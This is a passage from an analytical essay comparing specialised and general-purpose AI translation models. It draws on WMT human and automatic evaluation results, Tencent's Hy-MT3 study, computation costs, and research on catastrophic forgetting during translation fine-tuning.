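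These comparisons include three kinds of specialist. Encoder–decoder translators work like Google's 2016 network and learned mostly from translated text. Commercial services such as DeepL and Google Translate reveal little about how their systems work. Most new specialists are language models that developers have trained further on translation, and these come much closer to the best generalists in quality than the other two kinds do.

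### From GPT-4 to the 2025 test

GPT-4 did well at WMT in 2023 but did not lead overall. In 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a generalist, won in nine of eleven language pairs, more than any other system. Tower-70B, a specialist from the translation company Unbabel, did best among the systems entered by participating teams, winning in eight pairs, some of them jointly with Claude. Automatic metrics had ranked Tower-70B first in all eleven.

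By 2025, ordinary news stories had become too easy to translate to reveal differences between the best systems. Kocmi and colleagues therefore used a program that predicts from the source text alone how badly systems will translate it. They kept the hardest news articles, social media threads and video clips. The English news consisted of opinion pieces, which use more complex language than event reports. The clips came with automatic transcripts that contained errors. The researchers also used two chapters of a new amateur story, but had too little fiction to select for difficulty. They then sent graders the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most.

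The graders were mostly professional translators, linguists or experienced evaluators, though one university's group included students. A paid crowd of bilingual speakers handled six language pairs, and a single person graded everything from Czech into German and from English into Czech. People couldn't grade all 60 systems, so about 18 were selected for each language pair using automatic metrics, with places reserved for small open models. A system that scored far too low on those metrics might never have been graded by people.

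### What the graders preferred

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a generalist running in thinking mode, was the best machine system or tied for best in 14 of the 16 language pairs. The strongest small open system was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a specialist with 7 billion parameters built on Tencent's Hunyuan model. The table gives average scores for the 14 pairs that people graded from 0 to 100. "Best specialist" means the highest-scoring model that a team had trained further for translation. The pairs are ordered from the specialists' best result against Gemini to their worst.

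| Translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best specialist | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 83.8 | 84.0 | 88.2 | 88.4 (Algharb) | 82.1 |
| English to Italian | 79.4 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 79.4 (GemTrans) | None |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 83.7 | 79.9 | 85.7 (Algharb) | 89.2 |
| English to Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.9 | 88.4 | 90.0 (Algharb) | 87.3 |
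| Czech to Ukrainian | 92.9 | 92.1 | 91.8 | 91.8 (Shy) | 90.1 |
| English to Czech | 88.7 | 80.8 | 87.1 | 87.1 (Shy) | 84.5 |
| English to Serbian | 94.2 | 92.5 | 92.2 | 92.2 (Shy) | 88.7 |
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 76.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 (Shy) | 70.5 |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 | 87.2 (Shy) | 82.8 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 82.8 | 1.7 | 91.1 (Algharb) | 92.6 |
| English to Maasai | 9.8 | Not graded | 4.8 | 4.8 (Shy) | 9.6 |
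| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 72.2 | 70.3 | 72.6 (Wenyiil) | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 68.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 (Shy) | 87.5 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 77.0 | 3.2 | 34.6 (Command A-WMT) | 78.5 |

For the other two pairs, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, professionals marked errors under MQM. Over all 16 pairs, the best specialist beat every generalist in one (Chinese), tied with the best generalist in four (Italian, Japanese, Ukrainian from English, and Korean) and lost in eleven. This comparison favours the specialists because it uses whichever one did best in each pair, which a customer would have to know in advance.

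The losses are often small, however. If Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Maasai are excluded, Gemini averages 86.0 over the remaining eleven rows, Shy-hunyuan-MT 82.5 and GPT-4.1 82.4. On those languages, a specialist small enough to run on a single good graphics card therefore matched OpenAI's general model and scored three and a half points below Google's. Adding back Egyptian Arabic and Bhojpuri lowers GPT-4.1's average slightly, to 82.0, and Shy-hunyuan-MT's to 70.2.

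Human translations were outside the top group in most language pairs. Gemini equalled or beat them in ten pairs, and Shy-hunyuan-MT did so in eight. The human translations were ordinary agency work on texts chosen to be difficult. Kocmi and colleagues point out that they had not necessarily received the revision that a sworn translation or a published novel gets, so "better than human" here means better than a decent commercial translation.

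One researcher's review of part of the Serbian output, covering 40 documents in nine translations, provides a small check on the official ranking. Gemini was clearly ahead of the human translator, who was about level with Shy-hunyuan-MT and GPT-4.1. Only 15 translations had no errors: seven by Gemini, five by Shy-hunyuan-MT and three by the human. One person's review of one language is weak evidence, but it supports the view that a strong specialised translator is somewhat behind the best general model.

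Fiction, which Hofstadter would have expected machines to translate badly, got the highest scores of any type of text. The top scores for translation into Japanese were 98.4 for the story and 86.3 for the video clips. But the story had not gone through the selection for difficulty, and graders who count errors may not notice when the author's voice is lost. Garbled transcripts probably explain much of the trouble with speech. Researchers also designed six extra test sets to expose weaknesses, and leading systems still had difficulty with non-standard spelling, complex sentences, technical terms and grammatical gender in some languages.

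### Why the metrics ranked a specialist first

Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Human graders later ranked it first among the machine systems only in Korean, where it tied with Gemini. Its median position among machine systems in the human ranking was fourth.

The most likely reason is metric interference. For most languages, the automatic ranking averaged five scores, and Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it on metrics closely related to three of them. Two of the three came from GEMBA, a prompt for language-model judges, run once with GPT-4.1 and once with Cohere's Command A. The third came from XCOMET, a learned metric. Shy-hunyuan-MT's reinforcement learning used rewards from GEMBA run on DeepSeek V3 and from a larger version of XCOMET. The organisers had included GEMBA partly to reduce the advantage of systems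 that use metrics to choose among their outputs, but then found that some teams had trained on GEMBA too.

For Egyptian Arabic, the metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first and GPT-4.1 well behind it, but people scored Shy-hunyuan-MT at 3.2 and GPT-4.1 at 77.0. Several other specialised translators also did far worse in the human ratings than on the metrics. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of newspapers, instead of Egyptian Arabic, and a metric without a target-language label can miss that error.

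Metrics also often fail to identify the best of several strong translations, even when nobody has tuned the translations to the metrics. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) took passages from the 2025 test, drew eight translations of each at random, and checked how often a metric picked the one that people had scored highest. Guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. For English to Chinese, six standard metrics succeeded between 14 and 18 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4, comparing the translations two at a time, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time for Chinese and 36 per cent for Russian. The graders for Chinese often disagreed with one another, which limits how well any judge could do on that language.

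When the leading translations are this close, the choice of human grading method can also change which one ranks first. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared several methods on the same systems. A system from the dubbing company Dubformer came first under two versions of ESA, but a human translation came first under the paper's own, more detailed method.

A developer's announcement that its specialist beats a famous generalist on XCOMET or GEMBA is therefore weak evidence by itself. The scores have some value, since Shy-hunyuan-MT, which ranked first on the automatic metrics, was also the best of the small open systems, winning that category in ten language pairs. But in both 2024 and 2025, a specialist led the automatic ranking while a generalist won overall in the human grading. Because the error favoured specialists both times, one should discount their automatic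 scores more heavily than those of generalists.

### Older translators and commercial services

Few teams still enter translation-only models in the competition. In 2025 nearly every outside team used a language model. Charles University in Prague entered two encoder–decoder systems it had trained from scratch, each with under a billion parameters, and neither was shortlisted for human grading.

The organisers added a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB, Meta's 2022 encoder–decoder for 200 languages. It scored 53.5 in Serbian, compared with Gemini's 94.2, and 24.1 in Icelandic, compared with Gemini's 77.6. The DLUT_GTCOM entry used an encoder–decoder together with a general model, Gemma 3 27B, and scored 77.2 in Serbian. The smaller Gemma 3 12B scored 74.8 in Serbian without translation training, and another team got 77.6 from it just by prompting, so most of DLUT_GTCOM's advantage over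 NLLB probably came from the language model.

In Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, however, NLLB's score of 75.6 was statistically tied with those of two very large general models, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. NLLB is small and three years older than the models it was compared with, so we can't tell from these results how well a translation-only model would do with today's data and computing power.

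Commercial services are harder to judge because WMT hides their names. ONLINE-B, the one that reached the graders in 2025, was level with Shy-hunyuan-MT at 90.6 in Serbian, though the later review suggested that the official graders had scored it too high. It scored 60.2 in Estonian, above Claude 4 at 53.0 but far below Gemini at 78.8, and only 1.7 in Egyptian Arabic.

A later comparison names two services. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialised translator that Cohere built on its general model Command A+, and compares it with other systems under a trillion parameters. The scores are automatic and come from Cohere itself, and the lead author also helps organise WMT, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. The GEMBA scores below are for WMT's 2026 texts, and the XCOMET scores are for an older set. The last column shows how well each system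 handles a glossary of required terms.

| System | Kind | GEMBA | XCOMET | Terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | Specialist, 2026 | 83.6 | 80.6 | 89.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Generalist | 81.6 | 78.3 | 91.2 |
| DeepL NextGen | Commercial service | 81.4 | 81.8 | 47.8 |
| Command A+ | Generalist, base of North Small Translate | 76.5 | 81.0 | 68.7 |
| Command A Translate | Specialist, 2025 | 70.0 | 76.9 | 56.9 |
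| Google Translate | Commercial service | 68.2 | 80.8 | 38.1 |

DeepL scores about as well as general language models on plain translation by both metrics, XCOMET and GEMBA. Google Translate scores nearly as well as DeepL on XCOMET but much worse on GEMBA, and it would take human grading to tell which metric is more accurate. Both services score poorly on terminology, so a company that needs its product names rendered the same way every time may prefer a language model even if DeepL's sentences are as good.

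### What further training adds to a language model

WMT's 2025 scores allow a direct comparison between a specialist and its own base in a few cases, because people graded both.

| General base | Specialist built on it | Pairs with 0–100 scores for both | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | UvA-MT | 4 | +9.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | GemTrans | 5 | +1.3 |
| Command A (111B), without Egyptian Arabic | Command A-WMT | 6 | +2.0 |
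| Command A (111B), Egyptian Arabic only | Command A-WMT | 1 | −39.4 |

Specialising usually helped, and it helped the smallest model most. UvA-MT improved on its base by 18 points in Italian and 14 in Icelandic, but by less than 3 in German and Serbian. The two larger models typically gained a point or two, and each did slightly worse than its base in one European language. The table can't establish that smaller models generally gain more, because the models came from different teams, used different methods and were compared on different small sets of languages. GemTrans and Command A-WMT also corrected or selected among their outputs, so training accounts for only part of their gains.

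These results fit the shared-base view better than its rivals. UvA-MT translated better than Gemma 3 12B, which suggests that specialising improves quality. But specialists built on weak base models stayed well below Gemini however much their developers tuned them, which suggests that training on translation isn't the main factor.

Shy-hunyuan-MT is the most striking case of a small model doing well. In Icelandic it scored 63.2, against 16.5 for Gemma 3 12B and 10.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, both larger generalists. Two other specialists, Algharb and Wenyiil, were built on the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3. Both outscored the 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 in all four language pairs where people graded the three together, and clearly outscored it in three of them. However, the organisers had switched off the larger model's reasoning, while the specialists' makers used extra computation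 to choose among candidate translations.

In Cohere's scores, its 2026 generalist, Command A+, beat its 2025 specialist, Command A Translate, on both metrics. Any tuning to the metrics should have favoured the specialist, so this result is fairly reliable. It supports the shared-base view's prediction about specialists built on old base models.

It is less certain whether Cohere's 2026 specialist, North Small Translate, is better than its own base model, Command A+. It leads Command A+ by 7.1 points on GEMBA but trails it by 0.4 on XCOMET. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere used GEMBA scores to select training examples and a language-model judge to supply rewards, so the GEMBA gain is the kind that turned out to be smaller when humans graded translations in 2025.

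A team can also specialise a general model without further training. Erlendur, an entry for Icelandic, added prompts and automatic corrections to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored 68.3, level with GPT-4.1 and 20 points above the newer Claude 4 given a plain instruction. Erlendur functions as a narrow service, but its ability comes from a general model, as in the existence argument.

### The 2026 results

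WMT (2026) announced a broader task in which each text would come with instructions, such as to use a formal voice, follow a glossary or preserve a data file's formatting, and graders would count a failure to follow them as a translation error. This change favours modern language models over older translation systems, which accept only a text and a target language. The broader task is also closer to what clients ask of human translators.

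*Best LLM for translation* (2026), a page on the model comparison site LLM Reference, lists average ranks from the human grading across language pairs. A lower number is better.

| Model | Kind | Average human rank, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Generalist | 4.8 |
| Qwen-MT-Lumen | Specialist | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Generalist | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Generalist | 17.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Generalist | 22.0 |
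| Command A+ | Generalist | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Generalist | 35.1 |

By these averages, Google's general model ranked above the best specialist listed, which ranked above OpenAI's general model. The order was similar in 2025. The site includes only models in its own catalogue, so another entry may have beaten all of them. It is also impossible to tell from average ranks how many points separated the leaders or which model led in each language.

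Automatic rankings of the 2026 entries again appear to favour specialists. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language-model judge to rank systems in 21 language pairs. Lumen, GPT-5.5 and a system called Wayfinder were consistently near the top, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 10.5. The paper calls all three leaders general-purpose, but the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) describes Lumen as specialised for translation instructions and Wayfinder as an ensemble of agents with a checking step.

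*In the Blind* found a still larger lead for specialists. On Google's MetricX metric, the specialist TranslateGemma had the best or nearly best average in most language pairs. But Google made both the metric and the model, and trained the model using automatic scorers. Given the earlier case of Shy-hunyuan-MT, this result deserves little trust until people have graded the same output. The same question applies to Tencent's newer Hy-MT3, which is also a specialist built from a general model.

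In the FACET ranking, translations that people made by correcting machine output had an average rank of 1.3, better than any machine's. Translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3, below Gemini. The judge may have rewarded polish, or it may favour text that began as machine output. The paper leaves that question to the human graders.

The University of Amsterdam's entry illustrates how the distinction between specialist and generalist systems is becoming less clear. In 2025 the team fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, but in 2026 it trained no models and specialised only the procedure for using general ones. It had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each write a translation and revise it seven times, then ran 142 comparisons between the versions to choose the final translation.

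The best general language models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Carbon, were released after the 2026 test's early July deadline for submitting translations. LLM Reference lists no human translation score for any of them. A fair comparison would set them against specialised translators built on equally strong base models.

### Languages with little text

The gap between specialists and generalists tends to widen where there is less text to learn from. In 2025, Gemini led the best specialist by about 6 points in Estonian and 14 in Icelandic, but had no lead in Italian. Human translators still beat every machine in both of the smaller languages, by 10 points in Icelandic.

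Language coverage explains part of this. A specialist covers only the languages its developers worked on. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 1.7 in Bhojpuri, but Algharb, with only twice as many parameters, scored 91.1 and was statistically tied with the human translator. So a small model can learn a language like Bhojpuri if its developers train it to. A generalist more often has some competence already, because its developers trained it on whatever text they could find.

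Small specialised models can still beat small general ones in these languages. A 3-billion-parameter model from an Icelandic institute scored 39.9 in Icelandic, more than twice Gemma 3 12B's score. That is useful to someone choosing between models that run on a cheap computer, but a translation scoring 39.9 needs heavy revision or a major rewrite, so an Icelandic publisher would do better to use Gemini and an editor.

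Egyptian Arabic is a different problem, since standard Arabic has plenty of text. Command A scored 74.0 on Egyptian Arabic before its developers specialised it and 34.6 afterwards. The further training probably made the model favour the formal Arabic that dominates collections of translations, and made it less responsive to the instruction to write as Egyptians speak. Specialising removed an ability that the task needed, which we would not expect from Drexler's account of optimisation. The developers were optimising for a measure of translation that didn't include the dialect.

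Automatic judges create a similar hazard for rare languages. At Cohere, reinforcement learning against a language-model judge made North Small Translate worse in a few languages with little text, because the judge was weak in them, and the team had to add a final round of training to fix this. *In the Blind* found that on WMT's 2026 texts, closed generalists answered in the correct language more often than specialists when translating into Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Penalising answers in the wrong language during selection shifted the results in the generalists' favour.

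Neither kind of system is much use for the rarest languages. Kocmi and colleagues call the machine output in Maasai, which is spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, largely unusable. Gemini scored slightly higher than the human translator (9.8 against 9.6), but the graders barely agreed with one another. Systems often wrote Swahili instead, an unrelated language that many Maasai people also speak. WMT added Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi in 2026, and some teams went back to older tools for languages like these. The programme includes a Northern Sámi system made from dictionaries and translation rules, and a Belarusian system that gives a language model dictionary entries as it works.

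## What generality adds to a translator, and what it costs

Every team at WMT chose its own settings and budget, so the rankings can't separate a generalist's skill from the effect of extra computing. *Hy-MT3*, a study Tencent published in November 2026, comes closer to separating them. It compares a new family of specialists with generalists released that summer and autumn, and runs many of the generalists twice, with thinking mode off and on. The largest specialist has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token.

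### A small specialist against recent generalists

Tencent averaged scores from four sets of texts. The first covers every pairing of 33 languages, and the second pairs Chinese or English with 64 languages with less text available. The third is WMT's 2026 test, and the fourth pairs Mandarin with five other languages of China, such as Tibetan and Uyghur. Two automatic metrics scored the output from 0 to 100. Tencent built one, TransRubric, in which language models list a translation's errors before they score it. The other, GEMBA, ran on an open OpenAI model. In the table, "direct" means thinking mode was off.

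| System | Mode | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3, largest version | Direct | 88.50 | 81.87 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Direct | 88.02 | 81.08 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Direct | 86.01 | 81.47 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Direct | 84.27 | 78.98 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Thinking | 94.09 | 82.68 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Thinking | 92.13 | 82.77 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Thinking | 92.08 | 82.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Thinking | 91.84 | 83.25 |
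| Qwen3.8-Max | Thinking | 91.45 | 82.56 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Thinking | 89.92 | 82.23 |

The specialist scored higher than every generalist with thinking off, but all six generalists in the table overtook it with thinking on. Another large generalist, GLM-5.3, still trailed at 84.20. Tencent left out Claude Fable 5.2, so the best generalist may be further ahead than these figures show.

The generalists' lead depends on the metric. DeepSeek in thinking mode beats the specialist by 5.6 points on TransRubric, where it ranks first, but by only 0.8 on GEMBA, where it ranks fourth and Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first. There is reason to suspect the TransRubric figure, because each score is the average of two judges' scores and one of the judges is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

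Language models sometimes overrate the output of related models. While building a translation model at Unbabel, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025, *Tower+*) found that scoring models based on Google's Gemma 2 overrated Gemma 2's own answers, so they switched to a different scorer for that stage of training. The bias can't be overwhelming in Tencent's study, since the same two judges scored DeepSeek's direct translations below those of Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi, but it could easily account for a point or two.

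TransRubric has other weaknesses. Tencent checked it against WMT's human scores using a Google model as the judge, not the two judges that produced the table. It did compare those two judges with ten annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. Shown two translations of the same text, the judges agreed with experts about which was better 59.9 per cent of the time, and the annotators did so 54.7 per cent of the time on average. Neither did much better than chance. Tencent also built the metric partly to guide its own model development, which risks metric interference even if no model trains on the scores directly.

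The specialist's half-point lead over Qwen3.8-Max is also fragile, because it depends on the ten directions between Mandarin and other languages of China, which make up a quarter of the average. On the other three sets, Qwen3.8-Max leads 90.4 to 90.1 on TransRubric and 86.7 to 85.8 on GEMBA. I would therefore call the direct comparison a tie.

Gemini 4 Argon also scored last among the six thinking generalists on both metrics, although WMT's human graders ranked earlier Gemini models at or near the top in 2025 and 2026. Human graders might well put the best generalists further ahead than these metrics do.

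### What a page of reasoning costs

Tencent calculates computation as 2 × active parameters × tokens written, so each token of reasoning in thinking mode takes more computation on a larger model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generalist with 40 billion active parameters writes 1,900 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token translation. By Tencent's formula, the translation alone takes 8 trillion operations, and the reasoning adds 152 trillion.

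| System | Active parameters | Tokens written | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, direct | 3 billion | 100 | 0.6 trillion |
| Generalist, direct | 40 billion | 100 | 8 trillion |
| Generalist, thinking | 40 billion | 2,000 | 160 trillion |

When the generalist reasons before answering, it uses about 267 times as much computation as the specialist. Its larger size accounts for a factor of 13 and its longer output for a factor of 20. By Tencent's own estimates, its specialist needs less than a trillion operations per passage, while Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro need more than 30 times as much even with thinking off. Thinking typically multiplies a model's computation by several times, and sometimes by more than ten.

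At this size, training on translation helped more than reasoning did. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a generalist with 3 billion active parameters, the same as the specialist. Thinking raised its TransRubric average from 71.6 to 79.9, still well below the specialist's 88.5 and at a higher cost.

The formula leaves out memory, software and the price a company charges. All 30 billion of the specialist's parameters must be held in memory, even though most are unused at any moment. Software also affects speed. Gowda, Gaido and colleagues (2026) timed translation systems on identical hardware, one passage at a time, in *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*. A model running on unsuitable software took 3.4 hours to do a job that the fastest system finished in 83 seconds.

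A service could avoid most of the computation by sending only difficult passages to the generalist. If the specialist translates everything and 5 per cent of passages also go to the thinking generalist, the average in the invented example is 0.6 + 0.05 × 160, or 8.6 trillion operations, about a nineteenth of what sending everything to the generalist would take. But the service needs a way to identify the passages the specialist got wrong, and a fluent mistranslation is hard to detect, as Bar-Hillel warned in 1960.

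### Where the extra quality comes from

Large models know more. Tencent tested this, with thinking off, by comparing TransRubric scores on long Chinese and English texts that take specialised knowledge to translate with scores on 5,000 everyday samples.

| Model | Everyday texts | Knowledge-heavy texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3, 1.8 billion parameters | 84.45 | 76.44 |
| Hy-MT3, 7 billion | 89.09 | 83.91 |
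| Hy-MT3, 30 billion (3 billion active) | 91.30 | 88.93 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 90.94 | 92.30 |

The largest specialist matches Qwen3.8-Max on everyday texts but falls 3.4 points behind on knowledge-heavy ones. It is also behind on those texts when measured with GEMBA, by 1.9 points. The largest Hy-MT3 model scores 7 points higher than the smallest on everyday texts and more than 12 points higher on knowledge-heavy ones. The 30-billion-parameter model also beats the 7-billion-parameter one by 5 points on knowledge-heavy texts, although it does less computation per token. The larger models seem to do better because they have more room to store facts, which is also Tencent's explanation.

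How well a model uses that room depends on its training. The previous specialist, Hy-MT2, translated a person's name, Xia Yuyu, as "the summer rains", and wrote that the rains had touched countless Chinese people. Hy-MT3 translated it as a name, though its largest version is no bigger than Hy-MT2's. The average score at that size rose from 76.8 to 88.5 between the two generations, with more than half of the rise coming from the 64 languages that Tencent had added. Developers can therefore teach a specialist a great deal before it runs out of room, but on TransRubric even Hy-MT3 mistranslated something in 31.8 per cent of the everyday samples.

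Reasoning helps in a different way. A model in direct mode writes its translation from left to right and can't go back, so an early word choice constrains the rest of the sentence. In thinking mode it can draft a sentence, find a pronoun that refers to the wrong person, and rewrite the sentence before the user sees anything. This should matter most where the first draft is poor, and on TransRubric it did. Thinking raised DeepSeek's score from 94.2 to 96.8 between English and the other widely tested languages, and from 70.7 to 92.2 between Mandarin and the other languages of China.

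The size of that second gain is doubtful. On the same Mandarin texts, thinking raised Kimi's TransRubric score by 14 points but lowered its GEMBA score by 0.4. Averaged over all four test sets, every generalist in the table that Tencent tested with and without thinking had a higher GEMBA score with it, but only by 1.3 to 3.7 points.

Alibaba's tests of its own specialist also suggest a modest gain. In *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model score translations from 1 to 5 for quality and for how well they followed instructions. Thinking raised the generalist Qwen3.7-Max from 4.40 to 4.63. Lumen, a 14-billion-parameter specialist, scored 4.60. However, the same DeepSeek model had supplied the rewards in Lumen's training, and it scored Lumen slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which WMT's human graders ranked above Lumen.

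The third advantage of a general model is that people can give it information it lacks. English "you" doesn't show whether a Spanish translator should write the formal *usted* or the familiar *tú*, and the model's stored knowledge won't include how a particular company addresses its customers. A client can explain that in a sentence, and can also supply a glossary or the previous chapter.

Specialists can learn to follow instructions too, often from generalists. Alibaba used Qwen3.7-Max to write most of Lumen's practice instructions and to discard examples that broke them. A general model with 32 billion parameters then served as the teacher, correcting Lumen's own translations. On Tencent's own test of translation instructions, Hy-MT3 beat Qwen3.8-Max with thinking off by 91.0 to 88.8 when there was one requirement, but lost by 79.7 to 82.8 when there were several.

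Greater general ability doesn't automatically make a model better at every task. Rei and colleagues gave the same two stages of training to models from two families, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was better at general chat than the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, but worse at translation. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also translated worse than Gemma, which had stronger foundations in many languages.

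### What training on translation can destroy

Training a model further on one task can damage what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Rei and colleagues measured this damage in several models specialized for translation. The first column of scores below shows how often a judge preferred a model's chat answers to those of Qwen 2.5 72B. The second shows how many general instructions the model carried out correctly. The third is a rating, from 1 to 6, of how well it followed instructions while translating from English into Chinese.

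| Model | Kind | Chat wins (%) | Instructions followed (%) | Instructions in translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-R 13B | Specialist | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.71 |
| GemmaX 9B | Specialist | 0.02 | 0.17 | 1.52 |
| Tower-v2 70B | Specialist | 4.0 | 51.2 | 3.14 |
| GPT-4o | Generalist | 61.2 | 85.2 | 5.81 |
| Tower+ 72B | Specialist with mixed training | 54.5 | 89.0 | 5.55 |

A translation service doesn't need to do well at chat, and Drexler would compare losing that ability to removing the passenger seats from a racing car. But the results in the last column do matter for a translation service. ALMA-R and GemmaX couldn't translate until the researchers took the extra instructions out of the prompt. The two models also often stopped after the first or second paragraph of a longer text.

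Tower+ avoided most of this because only about 22 per cent of the examples in its main round of fine-tuning were translation tasks. The rest included mathematics, code and general questions. Across 24 language pairs, it matched Tower-v2's score of 83.74 on a translation metric, but it scored 0.6 points lower on the 15 pairs that Tower-v2 was built for.

A more controlled experiment shows that preserving general ability isn't enough. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the generalist Llama 3.1 8B on a million pairs of Spanish and English sentences. They then asked both the original and the fine-tuned model for a formal Spanish version of "I am with you there, what is your favorite movie?" The original used the formal *usted*, but the fine-tuned model used the familiar *contigo* and *tu* despite the request.

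The researchers tried eleven ways of preventing such losses. One of the best known, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the training objective:

loss = translation loss + λ · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of parameter i and θᵢ⁰ is its value before fine-tuning. Fᵢ estimates how much the parameter matters to the abilities worth keeping, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Changing an important parameter therefore incurs a larger penalty than changing an unimportant one by the same amount. A simpler method, data mixing, adds training examples of the skills that fine-tuning might weaken. The last column below averages scores on tests of formality, grammatical gender and length.

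| Training | Translation (COMET) | General tests | Translation instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| With the penalty | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| With 2,400 mixed-in examples | 87.0 | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| The same, with instructions worded differently from the test | 87.0 | 60.9 | 33.7 |

The penalty preserved nearly all of the model's general ability but almost none of its ability to follow instructions about a translation. Scholz and colleagues suggest that translation training puts little pressure on the parameters behind mathematics or code, but constant pressure on those that control how the model translates. They didn't measure how individual parameters changed, so this remains a hypothesis.

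The benefit of data mixing disappeared when the test worded its requests differently, as the last row shows, because the model had partly memorised the original wording. Training on one skill also didn't protect another. Examples about grammatical gender raised accuracy on that task from 17.8 to 77.9 per cent, but control of formality ended up slightly worse than after ordinary fine-tuning.

The model gained only one COMET point for all this damage, because it already translated Spanish well. The tradeoff is much better when a model starts out weak in a language. A smaller Llama model's COMET score for Amharic into English rose from 45.6 to 71.5, while its score on general tests fell by about 6 points.

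Earlier work had found the same kind of harm. In *The Fine-Tuning Paradox*, Stap, Hasler and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning weakened abilities that older neural translators never had, namely controlling formality and translating whole documents. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned for some languages often get worse at others. This doesn't always happen. In the small-model experiments by Scholz and colleagues, German improved slightly even though it was not included in the training.

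These experiments trained fairly small models to imitate fixed translations. Other researchers have found that models often forget less when they learn from their own attempts, and both Hy-MT2 and Lumen were trained partly this way. The newest specialists score well on translation instructions, which suggests that developers can prevent the worst losses if they test for them.

### Terms, subjects and private data

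Specialists do best where a client's requirements are strict and relevant examples are hard to get, as with video games. Game text contains codes for a player's name or a change of colour, and one broken code can crash the game. Tencent worked with the developers of its game Honor of Kings to collect training texts and design a test graded by people. Hy-MT3 scored 89.6, against 88.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 88.6 for GPT-5.5, both in thinking mode. It got a term wrong in 0.08 per cent of samples, compared with 0.54 per cent for Gemini.

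This is the study's only comparison with generalists that used human judges, so it is stronger evidence than the automatic scores. But the same team helped supply the training data and set the test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were no longer the newest models. The result shows that a specialist can narrowly beat generalists at the task it was built for.

A contest on English and Turkish scientific texts gave a similar result with less at stake for the organisers. Systems had to correct a draft translation using a glossary of technical terms. According to FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2, the organisers' strongest baseline. Both kinds of model still followed the experts' terminology far less closely than human experts did.

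The organisers of WMT26's terminology task likewise describe scientific, technical and legal translation as far from solved. The year before, systems handled terms almost perfectly in single sentences but not across whole documents, and getting terms right often lowered general quality. Machine Translate lists the subtitle of the organisers' 2026 findings as "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them". If that is right, the advantage goes to whoever has the right glossary, and a hospital or a game studio can give its glossary to either kind of model.

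In *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, a Tilburg University dissertation, Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026) argues that data from the right field may matter more than quantity. A system trained only on chemistry texts will translate computing manuals badly, and a mistranslated dosage can hurt someone. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami cites research from 2024 in which even fine-tuned language models needed large amounts of specialised text to approach the performance of smaller systems built for one field. General models have improved a lot since then, so the size of that gap is out of date.

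The same dissertation also explores an alternative to fine-tuning. A user can put a few translated examples from the relevant field into a general model's prompt, and a program that estimates translation quality can help to choose them. The model can then use specialist data for one job without losing any of its other abilities. However, processing the examples adds to the cost of every page, whereas fine-tuning on them is a one-time cost.

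### How small a translator can get

If most of a general model's contents were useless for translation, developers could cut them out and keep a small, excellent translator. Gowda and colleagues tested this with a contest in which ten teams compressed Gemma 3 12B, a 22.7-gigabyte model. The organisers ran every system themselves on three language pairs.

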